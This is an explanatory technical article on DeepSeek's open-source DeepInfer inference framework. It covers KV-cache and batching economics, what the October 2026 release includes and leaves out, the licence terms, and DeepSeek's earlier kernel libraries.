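# DeepInfer: DeepSeek's open-source framework for running AI models at lower cost

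## How a large language model is served and what drives the cost

DeepInfer is the software that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek uses to run its own AI services. DeepSeek published the code on 20 October 2026. The company said in a post that it wanted to "help the community lower compute costs, reduce energy use, and make AI more affordable" (quoted in Wright, 2026, *DeepSeek Dials Up the Pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic*).

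DeepInfer handles inference, which means running a trained model to produce output. Engineers call this kind of software an inference framework or inference engine. Training comes earlier and sets the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. A company pays for a training run once, but it pays for inference every time someone sends a request, so inference costs grow with use. *DeepSeek open-sources DeepInfer, the inference framework behind its production services* (Riley, 2026) cites a document in which DeepSeek describes reaching a massive user base at a reasonable cost as "the core problem an inference framework has to solve".

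### Following one request

Suppose a user pastes in a contract and asks for a summary. The framework first splits the text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words. In this example, the contract comes to 4,096 tokens. The model's input and output are both made up of tokens, and AI companies charge per million tokens.

The tokens then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, the model computes a query, a key and a value for every token, each of which is a list of numbers. It compares a token's query with the keys of the tokens before it. The closer the match, the more of that earlier token's value the model mixes into the result. This operation, called attention, lets the model use a noun in clause 2 to interpret the word "it" in clause 40.

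A token's key and value don't change as more text follows, so the framework can compute them once and store them in the key-value (KV) cache.

The model handles the contract in two stages. During prefill, it processes all 4,096 prompt tokens in parallel, fills the KV cache and produces the first token of the summary. During decode, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time. At each step, it compares the newest token with everything in the cache, adds one key and value per layer, and produces the next token. A 300-token summary needs 299 such steps, and each can start only after the previous one finishes.

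The cache is bigger than one might guess. Anwar and Keshvadi (2026), in *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture*, work the size out for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). It has 32 layers, each with eight sets of keys and values, and each key or value is 128 numbers long. At two bytes per number:

$$2 \times 32 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 128 \text{ KiB per token}$$

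The contract alone takes up 512 MiB. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026), the cache of a model with these dimensions reaches 17.2 GB at a context of 128,000 tokens, more than the 16 GB its parameters occupy.

### Why computation limits prefill and memory limits decode

Most operators run models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips with thousands of arithmetic units that work in parallel. The parameters and the KV cache are stored in separate memory next to those units. Large data-centre GPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for this, and an Nvidia H100 has 80 GB of it. HBM is fast, but the chip still has to move every number from HBM to the arithmetic units before it can use that number in a calculation.

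Whether arithmetic or memory limits the speed depends on how much calculation the chip does with each byte it fetches. In prefill, the chip fetches a block of parameters and applies it to all 4,096 tokens of the contract. The arithmetic takes longer than the fetching, so the arithmetic units limit the speed. In decode, the chip fetches the same parameters to process a single token, then fetches them all again for the next one. The arithmetic units finish almost at once and sit idle until more parameters arrive. A chip with twice the computing power and the same memory would prefill the contract about twice as fast but write the summary hardly any faster.

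Engineers express this with the roofline model. If a chip can perform $P$ operations per second and move $B$ bytes per second, work that needs more than $P/B$ operations per byte is compute-bound, and work that needs fewer is memory-bound. According to Patel and Singh, attention during decode is far into the memory-bound range on essentially all current chips.

Moving data also uses far more electricity than calculating with it. Patel and Singh cite 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules for one 64-bit fetch from off-chip memory, compared with a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation on the chip. Those figures are for an older manufacturing process, but the gap of about a thousandfold has not narrowed much since.

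### Batching and the price of a token

If the chip must fetch all the parameters for every decode step anyway, it might as well use them for many users at once. This is batching, and it is the main reason anyone can sell tokens cheaply. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the arithmetic for the simplest case of one chip, short prompts and a model that uses all its parameters for every token. With $N$ parameters of $p$ bytes each and $b$ requests in the batch, a decode step takes

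$$\max\left(\frac{pN}{B},\ \frac{2Nb}{C}\right)$$

where $B$ is the memory bandwidth and $C$ the number of operations per second. The first term is the time to fetch the parameters, which does not depend on the number of users. The second is the time for the arithmetic, which does.

A hypothetical chip rents for $3.60 an hour, moves 4 terabytes of data per second and performs 800 trillion operations per second. If it runs a model with 8 billion parameters at two bytes each, fetching the parameters takes 4 milliseconds, and the arithmetic takes 0.02 milliseconds per request.

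| Requests in the batch | Time per step | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, whole chip | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 ms | 250 | 250 | $4.00 |
| 100 | 4 ms | 250 | 25,000 | $0.04 |
| 200 | 4 ms | 250 | 50,000 | $0.02 |
| 400 | 8 ms | 125 | 50,000 | $0.02 |

When the batch grows from 100 to 200 requests, the throughput (the tokens per second of the whole system) doubles. The cost per token halves because the model, the chip and the $3.60 rent stay the same while the system produces twice as many tokens. A framework can make AI cheaper in the same way, by raising throughput through better software instead of a larger batch. Past 200 requests, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, so the cost per token stops falling and each user's latency (the time spent waiting) gets longer.

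Erdil's simplest case leaves out the KV cache, which limits real batches at much smaller sizes. All users share the parameters, but each has a separate cache. If each of the 200 users has a 4,096-token contract and a cache like Llama's, the caches alone take up 100 GiB, more than an H100 can hold. Reading them would add about 27 milliseconds to the invented chip's original 4 milliseconds per step. A larger batch therefore usually slows each user down well before the arithmetic units are busy, and the operator has to trade speed against cost per token.

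The size of the cache therefore strongly affects the price. On an Nvidia L4, a smaller GPU with 24 GB of memory, Anwar and Keshvadi calculate that at most 15 requests of 4,096 tokens fit alongside Llama's parameters. A model that needed half the cache per token could serve twice as many users with the same memory.

Model designers can also cut the work per token by using a mixture of experts (MoE). An MoE model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the model that DeepInfer runs, has 552 billion parameters in its main network. It uses 8 billion of them per token during prefill and 16 billion during decode (DeepSeek, 2026).

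A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model saves computation but not memory capacity, because the next token may need any of the experts, so all of them must stay loaded. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a 552-billion-parameter model alone would fill about seven H100s. Batching is also harder because the tokens in a batch are spread across the experts. Each expert sees only a small share of them, so the batch must be far larger to give every fetched expert a useful amount of work. An MoE model of this size is therefore cheap per token for a service with heavy traffic but rather expensive for an office with a dozen users.

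### What an inference framework does

An inference framework loads the model onto the chips, accepts requests, schedules the chips' work and sends the answers back. Most of the cost depends on how well it does the scheduling.

Answers differ in length, so some requests in a batch finish before others and would leave their places unused. Frameworks therefore rebuild the batch at every decode step and give each finished request's place to a waiting one. They also allocate and reclaim cache memory, and they detect requests that begin with the same tokens. For example, a company's chatbot may add the same long page of hidden instructions before each user's question. The keys and values for that page are identical, so the framework can store them once. Anwar and Keshvadi estimate that if 90% of every prompt is shared, the L4 that held 15 requests has room for 139.

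If the framework prefills a long prompt, such as a contract, in one go, every user who is partway through receiving an answer sees it freeze. Chunked prefill splits the prompt into pieces and runs each piece alongside the other users' decode steps. The user who sent it waits a little longer for the first token, but the other answers keep arriving and the chip stays busy.

Software settings can matter as much as the hardware. Anwar and Keshvadi ran the same model on the same L4 GPU under two widely used open-source frameworks, vLLM and SGLang, each with its default settings. SGLang sustained 1.94 requests per second and vLLM 1.40. SGLang had a finer-grained cache, but it also split long prefills into chunks by default on that chip, while vLLM did not. Turning on chunking in vLLM closed 78% of the throughput gap at the load where the gap had been widest. Both versions were old, and newer releases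 of vLLM chunk by default, so the experiment doesn't show which framework is faster today.

Kernels, the layer below scheduling, are small programs that each perform one operation on the chip, such as multiplying two matrices. A kernel typically reads its input from memory and writes its result back, and the next kernel then reads that result. Fusing several kernels into one avoids the memory round trips between them. DeepSeek replaced four kernels with one in one part of V4.1-Flash's layers. Together with a small change to the model's design, this halved that part's memory traffic.

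### Why agents have made input more expensive

An agent is a model that works in a loop, rather than replying once to a short prompt as in an ordinary chat. It calls a tool, such as a web search or a program that runs code, receives the result, and decides what to do next. Every call to the model includes the whole history so far. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, a 50-step task submits 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 50,000 tokens, or 1.275 million, though only 50,000 of them are new.

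*Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 761 million model calls from GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, in June 2026. According to *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026), the median call carried 68,000 tokens of context and produced 247 tokens, while typical chat prompts have a median of 750 to 1,050 tokens. About 63,000 of the context tokens were already in the cache, leaving about 5,000 for prefill.

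This is why raw ratios of input to output are misleading. *CacheWise* (2026) reports that the ratio of prefill to decode tokens is about 21 times higher for coding agents than for chatbots, but this applies only to a system that discards its cache between calls. If the system keeps the cache, each call adds a small amount to a long stored context, which is how *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) recommends viewing the workload.

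Caching a token's key and value avoids a second prefill, but under ordinary attention every decode step still has to read them. *The SIMPLE Law* estimates that, with Llama-3.1-8B, the KV cache accounts for 13.3 times as much energy in the median Copilot call as in a non-agentic one, and that reusing the cache between calls does not change this figure.

Cached context was also the largest part of customers' costs in a study of coding agents. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. The median step read 119,000 tokens from the cache, added 875 new ones and produced 214. At the list prices for Anthropic's Claude Opus models, the cached tokens cost about 6 cents, and the new input and the output cost about half a cent each. Across the whole collection, cached context made up 59.5% of the cost,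 new input 29.2% and output 11.2%, even though providers charge only a tenth of the normal input price for a cached token. These are shares of what customers pay, and a provider's own costs may divide differently.

Losing the cache is worse, because those 119,000 tokens would then cost about 60 cents at the full input price instead of 6. Zhu and colleagues found that 95.7% of input tokens came from the cache, yet cache misses caused 3.8 times more prefill than new input did. Most misses came after the agent had finished and the developer had paused long enough for the provider to delete the cache.

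Providers delete the KV cache because keeping it ties up scarce memory. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) examines a research agent in Microsoft 365 whose median context grew from about 10,000 tokens at the first call to 68,000 at the thirtieth. The paper estimates cache sizes from the dimensions of a public model, Llama-2-70B, because Microsoft keeps its own models' details confidential. On that assumption, the largest 1% of sessions would each need more memory than an H100 has, and the model would be working for only 5.6% of the time the caches were held.

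DeepSeek says it designed V4.1-Flash for these "input-heavy" workloads. The part of the model's cache that covers the whole context takes 890 bytes per token, so a 68,000-token session needs about 60 MB, plus a small amount for the most recent tokens. The same session in Llama-3.1-8B, a far smaller model, would need about 9 GB.

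## What DeepSeek released in October 2026 and what it held back

V4.1-Flash is an open-weight model, so anyone with enough chips could already download it and run it with other software. But outsiders didn't have the software DeepSeek itself uses, on clusters that each process 155 trillion tokens a day by the company's own count.

DeepSeek said it hoped that sharing its experience would help developers and businesses raise throughput and cut latency, both on their own machines and in public clouds (Yang, 2026, *DeepSeek Announces Open-Sourcing of Its Internal Inference Framework DeepInfer*, in Chinese). It also promised to publish the inference code for its future models, and later performance improvements, in DeepInfer (Global Times, 2026, *DeepSeek announces open-sourcing inference framework DeepInfer to reduce compute costs, energy consumption*). The reports of that promise give no dates.

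Park (2026) gives the most detailed account of how much of a working service the code provides. The account, *DeepInfer*, is a post on a Korean forum for users of the machine-learning library PyTorch. Park looked through both the code and DeepSeek's description of it. The table combines Park's account with Riley's and other reports on the release.

| Part of a service | What it does | In the release? |
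|---|---|---|
| Offline engine | Runs a list of prompts through the model and returns the answers | Yes |
| Kernel libraries | Perform the individual operations on the chips | Yes |
| Distributed inference | Divides the model and the requests among many chips | Yes |
| Speculative decoding | Produces several tokens per decode step | Yes |
| SWA Bounded Replay | Reduces the computation in prefill | Yes |
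| Asynchronous scheduling | Prepares the next batch while the chips work on the current one | Yes |
| Structured output | Keeps answers to a fixed format | Yes |
| API server | Accepts requests over a network and sends back the answers | No |
| KV cache system | Stores caches so that later requests can use them | No |
| Disaggregation | Runs image encoding, prefill and decode on separate groups of machines | Partly |
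| Load balancing across replicas | Chooses which copy of the model handles each request | No |

### What the released code can do

Offline inference, also called batch inference, means running a model on prompts collected in advance. For example, an insurer that wants summaries of 200,000 old contracts can pass the prompts to DeepInfer from a Python program and collect the summaries when the run ends. Nobody is waiting for any particular answer, so the framework can keep the batch as full as memory allows, which is the cheapest way to run a model. Researchers can also use this mode to test the model on thousands of questions, and engineers can use it to measure how fast their chips run.

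The engine runs only V4.1-Flash. Riley reports that it loads an update numbered 1017 by default, which DeepSeek had released the weekend before. It also needs recent chips, either Nvidia's Blackwell data-centre GPUs or Huawei's Ascend 950, so it can't run on H100s as it stands.

This narrow focus is deliberate. Many of the techniques in DeepInfer are common across the industry, but DeepSeek tuned them to work together on its own model, according to Wallstreetcn's Chinese-language article *DeepSeek Is the Real OpenAI*. Developers who will never run V4.1-Flash can still study the code and copy parts of it into other frameworks. DeepSeek also borrowed from others. Park notes that it built DeepInfer mainly on vLLM at first and took ideas from SGLang and Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM.

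Structured output is useful when another program has to read the model's answer. The insurer might want each summary as a form with fields for the customer's name and the termination date. Even a model that usually fills in the form correctly will sometimes add an opening sentence or omit a bracket, which makes the program reading the form fail. Frameworks usually prevent this by checking which tokens the format allows at each decode step and ruling out the others. The output then always follows the format, though the date in it may still be wrong.

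SWA Bounded Replay is named after sliding-window attention (SWA), in which each token attends only to the most recent tokens. The release also includes a batch-invariant mode, in which a request gets the same result regardless of the other requests in its batch. Riley reports that the features that keep outputs identical across runs work only on Nvidia's chips.

### What an operator has to supply

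A company that wants to offer a chatbot, or to let its programmers use a coding agent, needs a server that receives requests, passes them to the engine and sends the tokens back as they are generated. Park found no such server in the code. The only entry point is a file for offline use. One component communicates over HTTP, the protocol of the web, but it is for measuring performance and is off by default. The missing server is probably the easiest gap to fill, because writing one involves little of the difficult work on the chips.

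The more important omission is the system that DeepSeek's online service uses to store KV caches for later requests. DeepInfer does manage the cache in the chips' memory during a run, and Leiphone's Chinese-language article *Another Major Open-Source Release from DeepSeek* describes how its scheduler reserves space there before each step.

The insurer would hardly notice, because the model reads each contract once. But in the 50-step agent task from the previous section, an operator who kept nothing between calls would prefill 25.5 times as many tokens as one who stored the cache. V4.1-Flash's small cache makes storage cheaper, but the operator still needs somewhere to keep it and software to retrieve it.

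Disaggregation is the only part that DeepSeek partly released. The company says in the README, the introductory file that comes with the code, that most of the work needed in the engine is done. Operators still have to write the components that coordinate the groups of machines. After prefill, for example, these components have to choose a decode machine with free memory and send it the contract's cache before decoding can start. Operators can also run the engine without disaggregation, in what Leiphone describes as a normal mode where the same chips handle both stages.

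DeepInfer includes code for one of two kinds of load balancing. The included code evens out the work within a single copy of the model, where some experts get more tokens than others and the chips holding the popular experts delay the rest. The release lacks code for distributing requests among several copies of the model, called replicas. A large service has to decide which replica gets each new request, and if too many long prompts go to one, its users wait while chips elsewhere sit idle.

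Park concludes that teams that need to serve V4.1-Flash over an API now should realistically use vLLM or SGLang, which both already support it. That seems right for most companies, but for a large cloud provider that already has its own storage and load-balancing systems, the engine could be the most valuable missing piece. Thibault Jaigu, chief executive of the AI infrastructure start-up Requesty, told reporters that DeepInfer makes DeepSeek's models easier to deploy but that companies still need computing power and technical skill, according to Wallstreetcn.

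### Why DeepSeek held parts back

DeepSeek says that its cache management and load-balancing code depends too heavily on its internal infrastructure to release yet. This problem is common with in-house software. Code that stores caches has to call a particular storage system, and code that distributes requests needs data on which machines are running and how busy they are. If both rely on private tools, the programs won't start for anyone outside the company. DeepSeek gave the same reason in April 2025, when it decided not to release its engine at all.

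Outsiders can't verify DeepSeek's explanation without seeing the code. DeepSeek also has a commercial reason to withhold the code, since stored caches and well-distributed requests do much to make a service cheap. But it has described how both systems work, in a deployment Q&A and in a post on the Chinese site Zhihu, which it probably wouldn't have done if its main aim were to keep competitors from copying them.

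The wording of the announcement is harder to defend. DeepSeek wrote on X that it was "sharing our production stack". In Chinese, it said it was making DeepInfer fully open source, and its closing statement, quoted by Global Times, referred to "fully open-sourced models, operator libraries, and inference frameworks". That is fair if "inference frameworks" means the engine, whose code DeepSeek has published under a standard open-source licence, but wrong if it means everything DeepSeek needs to serve its users. DeepSeek's own documentation lists what is missing. Wallstreetcn, in an article full of praise for the company, also points out that the release is not a complete inference stack.

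The release is still unusual. AI companies typically guard such production techniques closely, Bloomberg noted on 21 October in a report published by Deccan Chronicle as *DeepSeek Unveils Open-Source Tool to Cut AI Operating Costs* (2026). Caijing's Chinese-language report *DeepSeek Announces Open-Sourcing of Its Native Inference Framework* (2026), which comes from the newspaper 21st Century Business Herald, gives the commercial reason. When a company publishes a model's parameters, any hosting firm can sell access to the model and undercut the developer. Keeping the framework private leaves those firms with higher costs, which helps the developer protect its revenue.

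The same report makes two stronger claims. The first is that DeepSeek is the first leading model company in the world to open the framework it runs itself. Whether that is true depends on the definition, because Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, had already published RTP-LLM, an engine it uses in its shopping services. The second is that cloud companies can now come close to DeepSeek's own performance and cost, and that the largest might even beat it if they schedule their load well. This is plausible for offline work, but for agents it holds only if the cloud company has a cache system about as good as DeepSeek's. Caijing does not mention that DeepSeek left its cache system out of the release.

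### What the licences allow

DeepSeek released DeepInfer under the Apache License 2.0, a standard licence that vLLM also uses. Anyone may run, change, sell and share the code for any purpose, free of charge. A company that improves DeepInfer can keep its improvements secret.

Anyone who distributes the code, changed or not, must include a copy of the licence, keep the existing copyright and attribution notices, and mark the files they have changed. If the code comes with a NOTICE file, they must also pass on the attributions in it. Selling a model's answers over the internet does not count as distributing the software, so a hosting company that keeps DeepInfer on its own machines has almost no conditions to meet. It can't use DeepSeek's name as a brand, though, and it gets no warranty.

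Apache 2.0 also includes a patent grant. A patent can cover a method no matter who writes the code, so a company with a copyright license for a program could still face a patent claim for running it. Under Apache 2.0, everyone who contributes code also licenses any of their patents that the contribution necessarily infringes. If DeepSeek holds a patent on SWA Bounded Replay, it can't sue a company for using the version in DeepInfer. A user who files a lawsuit claiming that DeepInfer infringes a patent loses this protection.

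The patent grant does not cover patents held by people who never contributed to the code. It probably doesn't cover the parts DeepSeek held back either. An operator who builds a cache system from DeepSeek's published description is writing new code, and DeepSeek has licensed patents only for what it contributed. Companies planning to do this on a large scale should ask a lawyer.

None of this applies to the model itself. DeepInfer is source code, while the model's parameters are a separate set of files, and developers often release the two under different terms. When DeepSeek published its V3 model in December 2024, it put the code under the permissive MIT licence but the parameters under its own licence, which prohibited military use, among other things. An operator therefore needs to read the licences for both DeepInfer and V4.1-Flash, as well as those for the kernel libraries, which DeepInfer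 pulls in from separate projects.

On the same day, DeepSeek released deepseek-recipe, a component that converts between common API formats and the token sequences the model uses. Reports differ on whether its licence is MIT or Apache 2.0, so operators may want to check the project's licence file. Both licences allow commercial use, and the main difference is that only Apache 2.0 includes an explicit patent grant.

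### Changes since the release

In an article dated 29 October, Leiphone still describes DeepInfer as offline only, with the cache storage and the load balancing across replicas not fully public. But Leiphone also writes that DeepSeek released the code "yesterday", and much of the text may therefore date from 21 October. Press coverage from November and early December does not make clear whether DeepSeek has added any of the missing parts. An operator should check the current code before spending months building replacements.

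## The serving software DeepSeek had published before

DeepSeek began publishing parts of its serving software 20 months before it released DeepInfer. An operator can use these parts without DeepInfer, and anyone who runs a DeepSeek model on vLLM or SGLang probably already does. Most of them are kernel libraries, so the operator still needs a framework to run the model.

### The February 2025 releases

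DeepSeek announced five releases during what it called Open Source Week, the last week of February 2025. The Standard's *DeepSeek kicks off* reported that the first was FlashMLA, an attention library DeepSeek already used in its own services. The table lists the parts that matter for inference, with speeds from *open infra index* (2025), DeepSeek's summary of the week.

| Part | What it does | Speed, according to DeepSeek | Hardware |
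|---|---|---|---|
| FlashMLA | Attention during decode | 3,000 GB/s when memory-bound, 580 trillion operations per second when compute-bound | Nvidia H800 |
| DeepEP | Communication between chips that hold different experts | No figure | Nvidia GPUs, within and between machines |
| DeepGEMM | Matrix multiplication | Up to 1,350 trillion 8-bit operations per second | Nvidia Hopper GPUs |
| Expert load balancer (EPLB) | Assignment of experts to chips | No figure | Not specific to one chip |
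| 3FS | File storage across many machines | 6.6 TiB/s for all reads together, over 40 GiB/s per client machine for cache lookups | 180-node cluster for the total |

Hopper is the generation of Nvidia chips before Blackwell. It includes the H100 and the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower links between chips.

FlashMLA computes multi-head latent attention (MLA), a DeepSeek design that stores one compressed list of numbers per token instead of many separate keys and values. The list takes up 1,152 bytes per layer, compared with 4,096 bytes for the keys and values in Llama-3.1-8B. Attention during decode is limited by how fast the GPU can read memory, so memory speed matters more than computing speed. FlashMLA came within about 10% of the H800 GPU's maximum read speed of about 3,350 GB per second.

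That was a peak, and typical work runs slower. Eight days after the release, the Stanford group Hazy Research (2025) published ThunderMLA, which merges FlashMLA's two kernels into one and runs 20% to 35% faster in conditions the group considers realistic. Even ThunderMLA read only 1,520 GB per second on a workload the group chose as representative.

DeepEP handles the communication between chips that a mixture-of-experts model needs. Each layer of V4.1-Flash has 384 experts, and each token uses six of them. If an operator spreads the experts over 64 chips, each chip holds six, and a token's six experts may be on six different chips. In each of the 40 layers, the chips have to send the token to its experts (dispatch) and collect the results (combine). DeepEP has one set of kernels for prefill, where throughput matters most, and another for decode, where low delay matters most.

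DeepSeek later rewrote the library. According to Machine Heart's *DeepSeek Unveils Tile Kernels and DeepEP V2*, the new version is up to 1.3 times as fast at its peak and uses a quarter as many of the GPU's processing blocks. Using fewer blocks may matter more than the extra speed, because a block that is busy moving data can't do the model's arithmetic.

The "GEMM" in DeepGEMM stands for general matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a model's arithmetic. The speed DeepSeek reports is about two thirds of a Hopper chip's theoretical maximum with 8-bit numbers.

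The expert load balancer makes extra copies of the busiest experts and places them on different chips. If one expert receives four times as many tokens as the average, four copies can each take an average share. Each extra copy takes up memory.

3FS combines the solid-state drives of many machines into one file system, which DeepSeek uses to store training data and KV caches. A 68,000-token session in V4.1-Flash has a cache of about 60 MB, which a machine could fetch in under 2 milliseconds at 40 GiB/s. 3FS only stores the files, so an operator has to write the software that decides which caches to keep.

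### Why DeepSeek kept its engine private in 2025

Outsiders did not get DeepSeek's speed from these parts alone. At the end of the week, the company published an overview of its own service, in which it reported that a machine with H800 GPUs handled 73,700 input tokens per second during prefill or 14,800 output tokens per second during decode. A commenter on Hacker News reported about 5,000 tokens per second from vLLM with typical chat prompts and 12,000 with random text. The comparison is rough, because DeepSeek's input figure includes tokens that were already in its cache. But the commenter also pointed to DeepSeek's different way of dividing the work among machines, which none of the published libraries provided.

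In April 2025, DeepSeek explained in *The Path to Open-Sourcing the DeepSeek Inference Engine* why it would not publish the engine itself. The engine had started as a fork of vLLM, a copy that DeepSeek then developed separately. The fork was more than a year old, and DeepSeek had changed it so heavily for its own models that others would have struggled to extend it. The engine also depended on internal tools for managing DeepSeek's clusters. DeepSeek, which described itself as "a small research team focused on developing better models", did not have enough people to maintain a large public project.

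All three reasons are believable. vLLM changes quickly, so its developers could not easily have merged code from a year-old copy. Once a company publishes an engine, outside users start reporting faults on hardware the company doesn't own.

DeepSeek promised to turn reusable features into separate libraries and to share its optimisations with existing projects. It also said it would work with those projects before each model launch so they could run the new model well from the first day.

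### The kernels DeepSeek published in 2026

DeepSeek kept adding to its libraries, and DeepGEMM came to do much more than matrix multiplication. The main addition was MegaMoE, a single kernel that does all the work of an expert layer, including the communication.

An expert layer has four steps: dispatch, two rounds of matrix multiplication, and combine. If each step runs as a separate kernel, the arithmetic units are idle while tokens move between chips, and the links between chips are idle during the calculations. MegaMoE divides the experts into small groups, which DeepSeek calls waves. While a chip calculates with one wave, it fetches the tokens for the next and returns the results of the previous one. If communication takes no longer than the arithmetic, it adds almost nothing to the total time.

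*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on the V4 models, gives the condition for this. If a chip performs $C$ operations per second and its links carry $B$ bytes per second, then

$$\frac{C}{B} \le \frac{V_{\text{comp}}}{V_{\text{comm}}}$$

where $V_{\text{comp}}$ is the number of operations the layer needs and $V_{\text{comm}}$ the number of bytes it sends. Each expert consists of three matrices of size $h \times d$, and each parameter takes part in two operations per token, which makes $6hd$ operations. The token goes out as $h$ one-byte numbers and comes back as $h$ two-byte numbers, which makes $3h$ bytes. The ratio is $2d$, or 6,144 operations per byte for V4-Pro, the largest V4 model.

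The links in Nvidia's GB300 systems carry 900 GB per second in each direction, enough to keep up with about 5,500 trillion operations per second. V4.1-Flash has narrower experts ($d$ is 2,304 instead of 3,072), so the same links would keep up with only about 4,100 trillion if the data travel in the same formats. If the chip calculates faster than that, it has to wait for data. Otherwise, faster links wouldn't speed up these layers.

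DeepSeek reports that, in general use, MegaMoE is 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as separate kernels, and up to 1.96 times as fast where quick responses matter most. DeepSeek describes the kernels it compared against only as "strong", so outsiders can't easily repeat the test. It tested the method on Nvidia and Huawei chips but published only the Nvidia version in DeepGEMM.

An independent test supports one of MegaMoE's design choices, which is to have each chip fetch the tokens it needs. In most earlier systems, the other chips send them. *Mixture-of-Kittens* (Sul, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on an NVL72, an Nvidia system that links 72 GPUs directly. With 64 GPUs, sending took 744 microseconds, including 135 for signals that the data had arrived. Fetching took 638 microseconds, and the signals added no measurable time.

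DeepGEMM also contains Mega-mHC, the four-in-one kernel mentioned earlier, and Mega-Gate, which chooses each token's experts. A separate library, DeepSelect, helps with long contexts. In most layers of V4.1-Flash, a token attends to the latest 128 tokens and to at most 512 entries from the rest of the context. The model scores the candidate entries, which may number in the hundreds of thousands, and DeepSelect finds the 512 with the highest scores.

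With this merging, 30 of the model's 40 layers each need only 15 kernels in prefill and 11 in decode. Eight others also select the 512 entries that later layers reuse. The model's first two layers attend only to the latest 128 tokens.

DeepSeek writes many of its newer kernels in TileLang, an open-source language based on Python. DeepSeek works with the TileLang developers but does not own the language. Programmers usually write fast kernels in CUDA, which runs only on Nvidia's chips and takes a lot of skill. TileLang's compiler handles much of the detailed work for programmers and can also produce code for other chips.

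Kernels written in a Python-based language can be slow to start. The computer's main processor has to check each kernel's inputs first, and doing this in Python took tens or hundreds of microseconds. The 30 layers with 11 kernels each need 330 kernel starts per decode step. At 50 microseconds each, the checks would take 16.5 milliseconds if they ran one after another while the chip waited. DeepSeek cut each check to under one microsecond by having the compiler generate the checking code too, which would bring the total below 0.33 milliseconds.

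DeepSeek published a collection of these kernels as TileKernels under the MIT licence. In the introduction to *TileKernels*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) thank Huawei for helping with the version for its Ascend chips. On Nvidia hardware, the library needs a recent version of CUDA and does not support consumer cards such as the RTX 4090 or older data-centre chips such as the A100, according to BestHub's *DeepSeek Quietly Open‑Sources TileKernels to Push GPU Performance to Its Limits*.

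DeepSpec trains the small draft models that propose tokens in speculative decoding, but doesn't serve models itself. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) released it in *DSpark*, together with finished draft models for preview versions of V4-Flash and V4-Pro. DeepSpec covers DeepSeek's own method, DSpark, and two earlier ones, Eagle3 and DFlash. An operator who runs V4.1-Flash unchanged has little need for it. But if a company trains the model further on its own data, the draft model's guesses may get worse because the main model's output has changed. DeepSeek avoids this by continuing to train the draft model alongside the main one, and DeepSpec lets others do something similar.

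### Who uses these parts

vLLM and SGLang adopted DeepSeek's kernels quickly. When DeepSeek released its V3.2-Exp model on 29 September 2025, vLLM (2025) announced support the same day. It used DeepGEMM to score the earlier tokens and FlashMLA to attend to the best ones, and its developers took a DeepSeek kernel written in TileLang as a reference for the selection step. Borrowing the kernels also brought limits. vLLM could store that model's cache only in blocks of 64 tokens, partly because DeepSeek had designed FlashMLA for that size.

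SGLang did the same for the V4 models in April 2026. LMSYS (2026), the organisation behind SGLang, lists FlashMLA, MegaMoE and DeepSeek's TileLang kernels among the parts it used. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that V4-Pro ran well on Nvidia chips in both frameworks from early on. DeepSeek therefore seems to have largely kept its promise about launches, at least for Nvidia users. SGLang also supported V4.1 by 10 September 2026, 40 days before DeepInfer came out (LMSYS, *SGLang and Miles Add Day‑0 Support for DeepSeek‑V4.1*, 2026). DSpark took longer to spread. vLLM supported it from version 0.25.0 on Nvidia chips and 0.26.0 on AMD chips, according to its *DeepSeek V4 Flash* guide.

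DeepSeek's kernels are not always the best choice. According to PyTorch, SGLang on GB300 systems uses MegaMoE when throughput matters most and kernels from the FlashInfer library when low latency matters most. DeepSeek reports its largest gains where quick responses matter most, but it measured them against separate kernels, and FlashInfer's may be better than those.

Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, stopped using DeepEP for training. Sul and colleagues report that the replacement trained models 1.41 times as fast on 512 GPUs in GB300 systems. DeepEP usually moves tokens in very large batches, which suits clusters with slower networks better than it suits an NVL72. The new system merges communication and arithmetic into one kernel, so the gain does not come from faster communication alone. DeepSeek has already made a similar change for serving with MegaMoE.

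Makers of other chips have produced their own versions of DeepSeek's software. *FlashMLA* (Li, 2025) links to ports for AMD's GPUs and for chips from the Chinese companies Hygon, Iluvatar and Intellifusion. AMD has also written a MegaMoE for its GPUs, with DeepEP as the baseline. *TileKernels Metax* (2026) ports TileKernels to chips from MetaX, another Chinese company.

Which of these parts an operator can use depends on the chip. DeepInfer does not support Hopper chips such as the H100, but SGLang can run V4 models on them with a separate 8-bit MegaMoE. The version with 4-bit weights needs Blackwell, according to SGLang's *DeepSeek V4* documentation. Even among Blackwell chips, the RTX 5090 and Nvidia's workstation cards lack instructions that DeepGEMM and FlashMLA rely on, and in May 2026 a developer had to write substitutes to run V4-Flash on them in vLLM.

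Few operators need to install any of these libraries by hand, because a framework that supports the model already calls the right kernels. Most of the work of combining them is in details such as the cache layout. The libraries are more useful to developers building a framework or adapting one to a new chip.

### What changed between April 2025 and October 2026

Outsiders can now start the engine without DeepSeek's cluster tools, which the 2025 version required. According to DeepSeek, the cache storage and the load balancing across replicas still depend on its internal systems.

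In 2025, DeepSeek gave its engine's heavy customisation for its own models as one reason not to publish it. DeepInfer is just as specialised and runs only V4.1-Flash, so DeepSeek evidently decided that a specialised engine was worth publishing anyway. That may have been the right decision, because the vLLM and SGLang projects had by then shown that outsiders could reuse code written for DeepSeek's models.

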